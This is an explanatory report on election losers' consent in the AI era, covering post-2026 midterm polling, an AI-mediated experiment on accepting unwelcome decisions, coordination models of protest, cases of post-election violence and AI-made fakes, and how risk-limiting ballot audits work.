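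Both experiments probably understate what leaders can do. By 2018, and certainly by 2020, most Americans, including people in the comparison groups, had already heard such claims many times. The experiments measured the effect of a few more statements, so they reveal little about the total effect of years of repetition. On the other hand, survey participants answer questions within minutes of reading a claim, and the effect of a single statement may be gone by the next day.

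Kousser sees politicians' talk of voter fraud as a matter of supply and demand. Only 15 percent of Republicans in the UC San Diego poll said politicians talk about voter fraud too much, so a politician who raises the subject risks little with them. Candidates who run on it in a general election may fare worse. NPR cites the advocacy group States United Action, which found that the great majority of election deniers who ran in 2026 for statewide posts overseeing elections lost.

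If a leader's accusation lowers supporters' trust, a concession might protect it. The closest test is the prebunking experiment by Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, in which statements from Republican officials led more Republicans to accept Joe Biden's 2020 victory, but those officials were not the defeated candidate. A prompt concession from the loser should be more persuasive, because it goes against the speaker's interest and comes before supporters have settled on another explanation for the loss. No experiment has tested this with a real candidate on a real election night, and such an experiment seems very hard to run.

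The Democrats' defeat in 2024 is consistent with this idea. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the vote, and 77 percent of Democrats trusted the count. In 2020 Trump did not concede, and 22 percent of Republicans trusted it. But the two parties already had different views of mail ballots and noncitizen voting, so the whole 55-point difference can't be attributed to whether the candidate conceded. Years of statements by party leaders had partly shaped those views, which makes the effect of a concession even harder to measure.

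In 2026 Trump accepted the results on election night but questioned them six days later, after prominent losing candidates had conceded. News From The States described officials and researchers waiting to see whether he would lead his party to claim fraud or to offer more ordinary explanations, such as dissatisfied voters and poor campaign messages.

The timing of the surveys makes them hard to interpret. Trump's reversal came on November 9, the day Pew began its interviews, so most of Pew's respondents had probably had a chance to hear it. States United and YouGov interviewed people from November 7 to 16. Their data could show the reversal's effect if researchers compared the change since October among Republicans interviewed on November 7 and 8 with the change among those interviewed later. The early group would be small, and people who answer surveys promptly may differ from those who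 don't, but their October answers would help correct for that difference. The published averages combine both groups, so the five-point rise in Republican doubt could reflect almost no change before the reversal and a larger one after it.

### What doubtful voters suspected

Voters in 2026 mostly gave old reasons for distrust. The Daily Beast reports that about half of Republicans cited fears about mail ballots and noncitizen voting. In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026*, about one in three Americans named voter fraud as the biggest threat to safe and secure elections. Van Green's October report for Pew, *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.*, found the parties divided over safeguards against noncitizen voting and over whether eligible citizens would be able to vote.

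Other suspicions concerned people in power. Nearly seven in ten Americans worried that politicians would pressure election officials to change results, according to Gallup polling in Semafor's *Midterm election fears run high, poll finds* (2026). Democrats worried more, but 56 percent of Republicans did too. Two-thirds of Republicans and more than half of Democrats worried that officials would mishandle ballots. *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (Gotta, 2026) lists the main sources of distrust in September as redistricting, the threat of immigration agents at the polls and Trump's repeated claims of fraud.

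AI is not among these leading reasons for distrusting elections, even though many Americans worried about AI-generated misinformation before the 2024 election. The way polls are designed may partly explain this. Respondents often choose from a list of reasons, and an answer that is not listed, or that few people pick, is unlikely to be reported. Researchers could test this properly by asking losing voters, after the result, whether they thought AI had changed votes, changed the count or faked evidence about either and, if so, whether they would otherwise have accepted the result.

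The next defeat may also fall on a party that, unlike the Republicans in 2026, did not buy most of the AI ads.

Defeated leaders abroad did not centre their complaints on AI either. Flávio Bolsonaro objected to extended voting hours in Brazil, and Benjamin Netanyahu alleged that voters in Israel had been bribed. Their supporters would easily understand both grievances. Bolsonaro's complaint had the further advantage that voting hours really had been extended, and anybody could find the court order.

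This is mildly reassuring, because it means that AI has not yet become a new main reason for losing voters to reject results. But people can fit new technology into old suspicions. A supporter who already believes Trump's claim about the voting machines needs only to hear, correctly, that AI can now find weaknesses in software to have a new explanation of how someone did it. Similarly, a forger could now use AI to make a convincing video for people who already suspect noncitizen voting. In both cases, a survey would record the old suspicion but not AI's contribution to it.

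### Whether the wide margins are a reason for calm

The Democrats' clear win helped in at least two ways. A lead of several percentage points is far larger than research on campaign ads suggests AI could produce. And control of Congress depends on hundreds of separate contests, so anyone trying to reverse the outcome by changing counts would have had to tamper with many of them undetected, in counties with different officials and equipment.

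A wide margin also reduces what a defeated leader can gain by claiming fraud. When a few thousand votes in one state decide a presidential race, a single lawsuit or friendly official might reverse the result. When a party is many seats short of a majority, winning one seat in court would not give it a majority, and candidates who refuse to concede may damage their own careers for no benefit. That could be why so many candidates conceded.

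Despite the margin, fewer than half of ordinary Republicans called the election free and fair. A lopsided result can even make people suspicious if they know hardly anyone who voted for the winner. Republican trust in the count was 30 points higher than after the much closer 2020 election, but the margin was not the only difference between the two elections. In 2026 Trump was not on the ballot, he accepted the result at first, and most of the prominent losers conceded.

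He also kept the presidency. A governing party that loses Congress in a midterm still holds the executive branch for two more years. In the worked example from the theory of self-interested losers, life in opposition was worth 20, and a party with a 10 percent chance of winning the next election preferred revolt, worth 40, to accepting defeat, worth 29. If keeping the presidency raises the value of life in opposition to 50, accepting is worth 50 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 59, and the party accepts. It would accept even if it had no chance of winning the next election. Midterm defeats are therefore easy to accept, and a party's acceptance of one is little evidence that it would accept losing a presidential election.

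It is reasonable to be calm about the midterms, but a presidential race would be a harder test if it turned on 5,000 votes in one state and involved a genuine fault in some machines, a well-made fake video and a candidate who never accepted the result, even for a night. After the midterms, which were an easy test, about half of Republicans did not trust the count. Democrats' trust, at 73 percent on the States United measure, depends at least partly on their having won, so it doesn't show how they would react to such a defeat.

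### An experiment in accepting unwelcome decisions

Most research on losers' consent treats AI as a threat to it, but Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, asked whether AI could strengthen it. They thought people might accept a decision they dislike if they had heard from those on the other side and understood their reasons.

The study's participants were 181 American adults, recruited online and balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. They voted on proposals to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to have companies strongly prioritise hiring at home before considering foreign applicants. Every participant then saw a message on screen saying that the decision had gone against their preference.

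About half of the participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system, which asked about their lives and their experiences of the issues. Separately, about half saw a map of the people interviewed before they learned the decision. A language model had read each interview, predicted how much the person would support the proposal and picked out passages about relevant experience. The map showed each interviewee as a small figure, placed further along the more support the model predicted. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, of a likely opponent, someone in the middle and a likely supporter, and could read and listen to extracts. They listened to recordings for about six minutes on average. There were therefore four groups of 42 to 48 people, who had the interview, the map, both or neither.

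The map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but that estimate is much less certain (p = 0.06, 90 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Participants' support for the policies did not measurably change. Losers' consent should look like this, with people trusting a decision more while still disagreeing with it. But losers' consent requires compliance, which showed the weakest of the three increases.

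Those figures also apply only to people who had not given an interview. Among people who had, the map's effect on trust was 0.53 standard deviations smaller, at about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when it went against them. This is a problem for using such a tool after an election, because voters have usually taken part, often passionately.

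Other differences also make it doubtful that the result would carry over to a real election. The decisions were simulated, and nobody's wages or job depended on them. No politician told participants that the other side had cheated. The comparison group saw little more than an announcement of the outcome, and one person in it described the process as "some bull". Elections already offer much more, including published results, party observers and recounts, so a map of strangers' opinions has less room to improve on them. Participants were also paid for an hour of attention. In a real election, the losing voters who most needed to hear the other side would be the least likely to spend six minutes listening to it, and some would distrust the tool because it used AI.

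Understanding why opponents voted as they did also doesn't address many losing voters' doubts about the result. A Republican who thinks that noncitizens cast thousands of ballots does not doubt that real Democrats had reasons for their votes. Hearing a Democratic nurse explain her views might make that person less hostile to the winners, which could make being in opposition more tolerable, but it offers no information about who was eligible to vote or whether the scanners counted correctly. It seems better suited to voters who believe that AI tricked the other side, because they would hear opponents describe experiences that didn't come from advertisements.

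To make the map agree with the announced outcome, the researchers selected which profiles each participant saw, so that supporters of a proposal saw a crowd that seemed to oppose it and opponents saw one that seemed to support it. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, though one of them concluded that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recorded voice among them. The voices were genuine, but the selection misrepresented the balance of opinion. Selecting profiles was a reasonable way to give everyone a comparable defeat, but it means that the tool increased trust in an outcome the researchers had fixed in advance. A government that had stolen an election could use the same method, with real citizens speaking sincerely, to help the losers accept the result.

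## When a rejected result leads to violence

Tens of millions of Republicans distrusted the count after the 2020 election, but only about 2,000 people entered the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Most people who think an election was stolen complain and carry on. One reason is that acting alone is dangerous and achieves little. Political scientists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do.

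### Why private disbelief rarely becomes revolt

In Fearon's model, a ruler falls only if some minimum number of citizens protest, and each protester gives something up whether or not the protest works. Someone who expects nobody else to turn out has no reason to go. If everyone reasons this way, a ruler whom the whole country despises can stay in power, because people can't see how angry others are.

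Because elections are public, they help people coordinate protests against a ruler. If a ruler cancels an election or rigs it blatantly, everybody finds out at about the same time and knows that everybody else has too. The same is true when a ruler's defeat is announced. A ruler who loses and stays can expect protests, so usually does better to leave before they start.

Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, work out who would join that crowd. In their model, a citizen protests if

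D > c + k × (1 − ρ)

D is how strongly the person wants to protest, which depends on how much they dislike the ruler. The fixed cost c covers things like lost wages. ρ is the share of potential protesters who turn out, and k is the extra danger of protesting alone, which shrinks as the crowd grows.

Suppose 100 people might plausibly protest, with c = 1 and k = 10. Ten of them hate the ruler enough to go whatever happens (D = 12), ten support the ruler and never go, and the other 80 have D = 5. If those 80 expect only the ten diehards to go, the drawbacks of protesting come to 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, which is more than 5, so they stay at home. If they expect one another to go too, the drawbacks come to 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so they all go. The same opinions can therefore produce a crowd of 10 or 90, depending on what people expect.

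An election result can settle which of the two happens. Nothing in the model forces an incumbent to leave with less than fifty percent of the vote, but everyone knows the number. If they all expect a large protest whenever an incumbent stays on with less, she will leave with 49 percent and no protest is needed. Little and colleagues find that this tends to work when results reveal a lot about the incumbent's popularity and citizens are not too polarised. Otherwise the legal threshold no longer determines whether she leaves. An incumbent may then wait to see how many people protest before deciding, which makes a change of power more likely to involve a confrontation.

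These models explain how citizens enforce an honest result, but the same logic applies to a crowd that wants to overturn one. The models treat protest as a single choice, so they don't distinguish a vigil from a riot. Little and colleagues also leave out the strategies of opposition leaders, who often decide when and where people gather.

### How doubts about AI could change what people expect

Doubts about AI could make revolt more likely by giving losers a shared grievance. In an extension of the model, Little and colleagues let citizens see a public report of how much fraud took place, and more people protest when the report shows more fraud. A false report could have the same effect. If half the country has watched a fake video of ballot stuffing, it may draw people to protest as effectively as a real one, because each viewer can assume that the others have seen it.

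A fake could also exaggerate the size of the crowd. If a clip convinces the 80 undecided people that 70 protesters are already in the street, the cost of joining seems to be 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, and they go. If only a few of them believe it, those few find ten diehards and the police when they arrive. *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* (Tariq, 2025) describes AI-made footage of mass protests circulating alongside real footage, and Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) covered another batch in September 2026. In Brazil's 2026 campaign, videos of an AI-made woman dancing beside Flávio Bolsonaro drew millions of views, according to *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026).

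But doubts about AI could also keep people at home after a real theft. Suppose a genuine clip shows officials stuffing ballot boxes, and each of the 80 expects everyone who believes it to march. If they think nine in ten of the group believe it, they expect a crowd of 82 and go. If they think half will dismiss it as AI-made, they expect 50, the cost rises to 6, and they stay at home. Even someone who filmed the clip and knows it is real would make the same choice. So a government that has stolen an election can keep its opponents at home just by convincing them that many of the others will think the evidence is fake.

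Governments already use a method like this with election observers. Daxecker and Schneider, in *Who Invites Whom*, argue that leaders who fear a bad verdict invite lenient monitors as well as strict ones, because a split verdict makes it easier for a cheating incumbent to avoid unrest. They find that this frequently works. Claiming that footage is AI-made might split opinion with even less effort, although nobody has measured its effect on protest.

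Which effect is stronger probably depends on who controls the information people trust. A losing leader whose followers believe him can rally them around suspicion of AI without any footage, while an opposition that relies on phone videos from strangers has more to lose when viewers start doubting every clip.

### Belief in fraud and protest in Nigeria

Daxecker, Di Salvatore and Ruggeri (2019), in *Fraud Is What People Make of It*, asked whether people protest because fraud happened near them or because they believe it happened. They studied Nigeria's 2007 elections, in which European Union observers recorded widespread fraud. In a May 2008 survey of 2,325 Nigerians, 17 percent said they had attended a protest in the past year, and about two-thirds said the elections had been unfair or had major problems. The researchers also mapped 651 incidents of fraud, violence and broken procedures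 from the EU report and identified the respondents who lived within five kilometres of one.

People who perceived fraud had about 45 percent higher odds of having protested. (The article gives 37 to 42 percent, but those are its statistical model's coefficients, which understate the change in odds.) A 45 percent increase in odds would raise a 15 percent chance of protesting to about 20 percent. The data are compatible with an increase in odds of anywhere from 1 to 110 percent.

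Living near a reported incident had no statistically clear link with protest. Within five kilometres, the estimated odds of protest were 36 percent higher, which is not far below the figure for perceived fraud but has a wider margin of error. At 10 and 20 kilometres, the estimated link was close to zero. The study is therefore better evidence that believing there was fraud is linked to protest than that real fraud has no such link. News of the incidents seems to have spread, because people who lived near them trusted the electoral commission less.

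The strongest predictor of protest was active membership in a religious or community group, which fits the coordination models well. Active members had about two and a half times the odds of protesting, perhaps because they knew who else would go. People who said they would not vote for the ruling party were less likely to have protested than its supporters, and perceived fraud was no more clearly linked to protest among them. The survey didn't ask how people had voted in 2007, so Daxecker and colleagues had to identify the losing side by how people said they would vote in 2008.

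None of this establishes that belief in fraud caused the protests. The survey measured both at the same time, and marching with angry people may convince someone that an election was crooked. The protests could have been about anything, and the survey didn't record whether they turned violent. The protest question was asked in May 2008 and covered the past year. Taken literally, that leaves out the first weeks after the April 2007 vote, when one would expect many of the election protests.

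### When observers condemn an election

Foreign observers' verdict on an election is a more public signal than an incident at one polling station. The dissertation *A Double-Edged Sword* (von Borzyskowski, 2014) found that a negative observer report was associated with a 35-point higher probability of post-election violence, according to the United States Institute of Peace, which gave the dissertation an award. Von Borzyskowski's later study of 38 sub-Saharan countries since 1990 found that elections were more likely to turn violent when observers condemned them, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Election Watchers' Criticisms Can Fuel Post-Election Violence in Africa*. Her book extends the work to more than 470 national elections in 70 African and Latin American countries between 1990 and 2012.

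She argues that criticism from a credible observer suggests the loser has more support than the official result shows, and gives the loser's supporters something to rally around. A favourable report can help calm a dispute for the same reasons. IFES's *Credibility Challenge*, a review of the book, adds that the violence may come from losers or from winners repressing a peaceful protest. Her figures therefore don't show that angry losers did most of the killing.

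Observers tend to condemn the worst elections, which might have turned violent anyway, so it is hard to tell whether condemnation contributes to violence. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, because researchers rarely know everything the observers knew. *Blaming the Refs* reports an experiment in which about 1,000 Kenyans read about an election, and a negative observer report lowered their opinion of its integrity. No experiment could ethically test whether a lower opinion in turn leads to violence.

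Even if criticism causes some violence, that doesn't mean observers should stay silent about fraud. Their silence would make it safer to steal an election, and the threat of protest persuades a defeated ruler to leave.

### When losing parties refuse to accept defeat

In *Sore Losers*, Piazza (2022) tested whether a party's refusal to accept defeat leads to terrorism. His data cover domestic attacks in more than 100 democracies from 1970 to 2018. They leave out elections with irregularities, which matters because losers who reject a crooked result have a different complaint. In *The sore loser effect*, an article in The Conversation, he reports that countries where every party accepted the result had about one domestic attack every two years. Countries where a main losing party rejected the result had about five a year, and countries where all the losers rejected it had more than ten.

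Piazza also compared public opinion in 30 democracies between 2017 and 2020. About 9 percent of people considered terrorism justifiable where all losing parties had accepted the result, compared with 27 percent where the main losers had not.

A tenfold difference in attacks is large, and the attacks came after the refusals. Piazza also controlled for each country's economy, ethnic diversity, history of political violence and government stability. But he does not list hostility between parties among his controls, and deep hostility could cause both the refusals and the attacks. The opinion data are even weaker evidence, because they compare 30 countries that differ in many ways. His results make it plausible that a leader's refusal raises the risk of violence, but the refusal probably doesn't account for all of the tenfold difference.

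### Washington and Brasília

The attack on the US Capitol began with a claim of victory. Donald Trump declared himself the winner while several states were still counting, and his campaign then filed and lost more than 60 lawsuits, as Piazza recounts. In December, Trump called his supporters to Washington for January 6, when Congress had to count the electoral votes. This solved the coordination problem for them, because supporters across the country knew when and where to go and knew that the others had received the same invitation. Members of two far-right groups, the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, made their own plans.

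Trump repeated the fraud claims to the crowd that morning and urged it to march on the Capitol. The crowd overwhelmed the police, and National Guard troops took hours to arrive. The violence left at least four people dead and 138 police officers injured.

Vice President Mike Pence had refused to throw out electoral votes, and Congress returned that night and confirmed Joe Biden's victory before dawn. Republican leaders in Congress were divided. Some blamed Trump, but 147 Republican members voted against accepting some of the results. Juries later convicted leaders of both far-right groups of seditious conspiracy. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump granted clemency to more than 1,500 people over the attack.

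In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro attacked the country's electronic voting machines long before he lost the October 2022 runoff. Donovan and Bowler cite research documenting his claims of a "rigged" election, which he allegedly used to try to persuade the military to reverse the result. After his defeat, his party asked the electoral court to annul votes from older machines, but the court refused and fined the party. Supporters blocked roads and camped outside army bases for weeks, so by January 2023 thousands of people who wanted the army to intervene already knew one another and had somewhere to meet.

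On Sunday, January 8, many more came to Brasília by bus and broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. President Lula had taken office a week earlier, so there was no ceremony to interrupt. Many rioters hoped the chaos would lead the army to intervene, but the army didn't move against the government. The capital's police did little at first to stop the rioters. Lula put the city's security under federal control, police retook the buildings that evening, and the authorities cleared the main camp the next day and detained more than a thousand people. State governors, some of them Bolsonaro's allies, met Lula in a show of support. The electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

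Brazil's response gave election losers more to fear from a failed revolt, while American clemency gave them less. In 2026, Flávio Bolsonaro's party recognised his defeat within a day, while Trump went back to hinting at fraud within a week. Two countries are too few to show that punishment caused this difference, and Trump, unlike the Bolsonaros, still held the presidency.

Neither attack depended on AI. Both leaders had spent months telling their supporters that the vote could not be trusted, and the supporters believed them without a forged recording. AI could contribute to a future attack of this kind by making the same claim more believable when it comes from a leader who has fewer loyal followers and would need better evidence.

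### Kenya in 2007

In both capitals, the losing side went to court before the violence, although it didn't accept the rulings. In Kenya, the electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner on December 30, 2007, after his challenger Raila Odinga had led in early counts, and Kibaki took the oath that evening. Odinga's party refused to petition the courts because it thought Kibaki controlled them. The fighting that followed killed 1,100 people and drove 650,000 from their homes, according to USIP. Some of it was between ethnic communities with old land disputes, and police shot many of those who died.

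An official inquiry later concluded that the records were too poor to establish who had won. Odinga's supporters therefore had a reasonable complaint but no institution they trusted to judge it, so street protest was their main way of pressing it. A power-sharing deal ended the violence and made Odinga prime minister. After his next defeat, in 2013, he took his case to a new Supreme Court, lost and accepted the ruling. Much else had changed by then, including the constitution, and Kenyans had fresh memories of the harm the fighting had done.

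### AI-made content in the violence of 2025 and 2026

No documented case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows AI-made content starting violence after an election. Some cases may have gone unrecorded, since rumours often spread through private messages and governments sometimes shut down the internet.

Tanzania is the best-documented case of AI-made content spreading during violence already under way. Before the election of October 29, 2025, the authorities had charged the main opposition leader, Tundu Lissu, with treason and barred his party from running. Protests broke out on election day. Police and people in plain clothes killed hundreds of protesters and bystanders, according to Nyeko's *Tanzania* (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A government commission counted 518 deaths but said the true number could be higher. More than 800 people had gunshot wounds, according to *Tanzania postelection inquiry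 shows 518 people died in last year's violence* (Associated Press, 2026).

The commission's experts found that some of the images were genuine and that others came from Kenya or Gaza. People had used AI to alter some of the rest, adding figures to a crowd or changing the background to look like Dar es Salaam, according to The Citizen's *Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate*. A separate viral clip appeared to show police officers protesting against the government, but the fact-checking organisation Africa Check found signs that AI had generated it. Protesters who believed the clip would have greatly overestimated their chances, since a ruler whose police have changed sides is close to falling. There is no evidence of how many of them saw it, and the internet shutdown must have limited its reach inside the country.

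These fakes can't explain why the protests began, because the party's ban and its leader's jailing had already given people a reason to protest. But they may have made the killings easier to deny. Africa Uncensored's *How disinformation was used to target protesters, activists and journalists in Tanzania* documents a coordinated campaign in November and December 2025 that used up to 30 hashtags and keywords to blame the protesters for the violence and call reports of the killings fake or "foreign-funded". The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle later examined dozens of videos and a leaked police report. It could not establish where and when every video was filmed, but it found strong indications that they showed real events, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026).

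The commission could have settled some of these disputes by publishing its evidence, but its full report was still secret as of May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026). So outsiders couldn't check which images it had judged to be fake. The Chanzo's *Tanzania Inquiry Blames Planned Attacks for Election Violence* (2026) reports that the commission described the unrest as a coordinated effort to disrupt the vote, and that opposition parties called its work a cover-up. A second commission is now looking for whoever planned, incited or paid for the violence, according to allAfrica. If it blames AI-made incitement, it will need to show which content people saw before they acted.

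In Cameroon, AI's role is only alleged. OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, says parties used AI-made pictures to fake large crowds at their rallies before the presidential election of October 12, 2025. It says the pictures undermined trust in the election but doesn't connect them to any violence. The opposition candidate Issa Tchiroma claimed victory before officials announced a result, and his supporters took to the streets because they thought someone was rigging the count. The protests grew when officials declared that Paul Biya, the 92-year-old president, had won, according to International IDEA's *October 2025* (2025). Security forces killed civilians, mostly by shooting or beating them, and at least three gendarmes also died. Tchiroma's unverified claim of victory explains the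 timing of the protests better than the AI-made pictures do.

AI could imitate that kind of early claim. *AI-generated fake results, deepfakes could fuel 2027 election misinformation* (Agbo, 2026) reports a warning about fabricated results in Nigeria's 2027 election. If convincing fake tallies were released while officials were still counting, every supporter of the losing side would expect the official result to match them and would know that the others expected the same. The real figures would then look fraudulent.

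## How audits check the vote count

A losing party that suspects tampering with the count can ask for a direct test, which isn't possible for most suspicions involving AI. If people voted on paper and officials kept the ballots safe, auditors can draw ballots at random, read them by eye and work out whether the reported winner won. They can do this without knowing who might have attacked the machines or how.

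### Why paper makes software faults detectable

AI can now find serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers could use it to look for flaws in election equipment. Officials test that equipment, but a well-designed attack could pass the tests. Texas law, for example, requires three tests of counting machines, one at least 48 days before Election Day and the others just before and just after the count, according to Voting Rights Lab's *Lessons From the 2026 Midterms* (2026). A program written to miscount only real votes might count correctly in all three. Testing machines with made-up votes during the election has a similar weakness, because someone could signal to the malicious code whether it is in a test or a real election, as Rivest (2008) points out in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*.

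Rivest also considered it effectively impossible to prove that complex voting software had no bugs that could change a result. AI may since have made such proofs more practical, but a losing party would still have to trust that the machines ran the proven software on election day.

Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wack, a specialist at the US standards agency NIST, proposed that voting systems be software independent (Rivest and Wack 2006). This means that an unnoticed software fault cannot change the outcome without leaving signs that people could detect. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A fault may still put the wrong candidate ahead on election night, but there must be other evidence that could reveal the error.

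Rivest suggests judging a system by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all its software. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because every later check would rely on records that the attacker's program wrote. A scanner that reads hand-marked paper ballots passes, because voters marked the paper before any software was involved. Officials can also count that paper by hand and correct the outcome without rerunning the election, which meets a stricter standard that Rivest calls strong software independence. Some cryptographic systems also pass. They give voters coded receipts that don't reveal how they voted but let them check that the system recorded their votes.

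The imaginary attacker already has complete control of the software, so better AI doesn't change which systems pass the test. It does make a successful attack on the machines more likely, but it can't alter marks on paper in a locked room.

Under voluntary federal guidelines in the United States, new voting systems must be software independent, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. But a system can meet this standard even if nobody examines the paper ballots, and unexamined ballots can't reassure a losing party.

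### How a ballot-polling audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots and has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. If the machines named the wrong winner, an audit with a 5 percent risk limit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count that names the right one. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance is usually much smaller, because most reported outcomes are right.

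A ballot-polling audit is the simplest kind because auditors need to know only the reported result. The version described here comes from *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012).

Officials start by securing the ballots. They check that staff followed the rules for storing and moving them, and they draw up a manifest, which lists how many ballots each box holds. Lindeman and Stark write that if officials can't show that nobody altered, added or removed ballots, the audit "might be mere theater".

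Next, officials draw ballots at random. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) reports that officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice 20 times at a public ceremony. A published algorithm turns the 20 digits into a list of ballots to pull, such as the 114th ballot in box 350. Anyone can enter the same digits on their own computer and get the same list, so an attacker who had taken over the officials' computers could not secretly steer the draw towards boxes unaffected by the attack. Pennsylvania also rolled dice to start its audit after the 2022 midterms, according to *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026).

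Officials must fix the order of the ballots before anyone knows the digits used to choose the sample. Otherwise, someone might be able to rearrange the ballots so that the sample favoured the wrong candidate. Observers must also be able to see every ballot in the sample and check how auditors read it, according to Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020), a guide from a nonprofit that promotes verifiable elections.

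The auditors then read the ballots one at a time and keep a running total, T, which starts at 1. In a two-candidate race where the reported winner's share of the vote is s, they

- multiply T by 2s for each ballot marked for the reported winner
- multiply T by 2(1 − s) for each ballot marked for the reported loser
- stop when T reaches 1 / risk limit, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5 percent.

Suppose the machines reported a 55–45 result. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.10, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.90. If 600 ballots split 330 to 270, just as reported, T is 1.10³³⁰ × 0.90²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit can end. If they split 320 to 280, T is only about 2.7 and the auditors draw more ballots. If they split 300 to 300, T is about 0.05. The auditors can keep drawing, or they can stop sampling and count every ballot by hand, in which case the hand count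 replaces the reported result.

The threshold of 20 comes from the mathematics of fair bets. If the race was actually a tie, half the ballots raise T by a tenth and half lower it by a tenth, so the average draw leaves T unchanged. T then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are worse than fair. If that candidate received 49 percent of the vote but the machines reported 55, T has at most about a 1.5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

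Ottoboni and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how many ballots an audit needs on average when the reported result is right:

average sample ≈ 2 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin²

At a 5 percent risk limit, auditing a 55–45 result (a margin of 0.10) takes about 600 ballots, and auditing a 51–49 result (a margin of 0.02) takes about 15,000. Lindeman and Stark's figure of 480 ballots for a 55–45 result is consistent with this. It is lower because they use a looser risk limit of 10 percent, though their test is slightly more cautious.

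The sample size needed hardly depends on how many people voted. The same 600 ballots would be enough for a city or for a country of 100 million. When Lindeman, Stark and Yates applied their method to 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, the median expected sample was 307 ballots.

The number of ballots an audit needs to examine can differ greatly from the average. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for audit sample sizes, about a quarter of ballot-polling audits need no more than 41 percent of the average sample. One in ten needs more than twice the average, and one in a hundred more than four times. An audit of a 51–49 race could therefore require over 60,000 ballots even if nothing is wrong. Officials would do well to explain this beforehand, because a losing party could easily take a long audit as a sign of fraud.

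The test can also cause a needless full count when the machines reported the right winner but overstated the margin. If a candidate with a reported 55 percent really had 52, T tends to shrink. Lindeman and Stark reduce this problem by subtracting a small tolerance from s before the test begins, which requires a somewhat larger sample.

### Comparing ballots with the machines' records

Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if the machines recorded how they read each one. The auditors first check that these records add up to the announced totals. Then they draw ballots at random, read each one by eye and compare it with the machine's record of that ballot.

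Suppose the machines reported 55–45 but the other candidate actually got at least as many votes. If the errors were swapped votes, the machines must have misread at least one ballot in 20. The chance of drawing 62 ballots without finding such an error is 0.95⁶², or about 4 percent. For a 51–49 result, the machines must have misread at least one ballot in 100, and it takes an error-free sample of 311 ballots to get about the same assurance.

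Lindeman and Stark publish a stopping rule for a 10 percent risk limit. The audit can end after n ballots if

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast. The machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote on o₁ of the sampled ballots and by two votes on o₂, and understated it by one vote on u₁ and by two votes on u₂. With no errors and a ten-point margin, 48 ballots are enough. One ballot that the machine counted for the winner but the voter marked for the loser adds 70 to that number.

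At a risk limit of 5 percent, the 4.8 becomes about 6.2. The table gives the resulting sample sizes, assuming every ballot has a valid vote for one of two candidates.

| Reported result | Ballot polling, on average | Comparison audit, if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 150 | 31 |
| 55–45 | 600 | 62 |
| 52–48 | 3,700 | 156 |
| 51–49 | 15,000 | 311 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 60,000 | 623 |

Comparison audits are harder to organise because the machines must be able to export a record for each ballot, and staff must find the matching sheet of paper among thousands or millions. Some states compare whole batches instead, which avoids the search but requires much more counting. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in its 2022 audit, and calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

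Either kind of audit would probably defeat the attack described earlier, in which a planted fault moved one in fifty of candidate A's votes to B and turned A's 10,000-vote win into a 200-vote win for B. The false margin is only 0.04 percent. A ballot-polling audit would need a sample larger than the 500,000 ballots cast, so officials would have to count them all and would find that A had won. A comparison audit would start with about 15,500 ballots. The machine's record would be wrong for roughly one in 100 of these, always in B's favour, which would also lead to a full count. The attacker could move more votes to widen the margin and shrink the sample, but the record would then be wrong for a larger share of the sampled ballots.

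### How an audit can fail

An audit needs a paper record of the votes. In 2022 Brazil's voting machines did not print ballots for voters to check, so when Jair Bolsonaro's party asked the electoral court to annul votes from older machines, nobody could settle the matter by checking a sample of paper ballots. The request may have had no merit, but a paper record would have made that easier to show.

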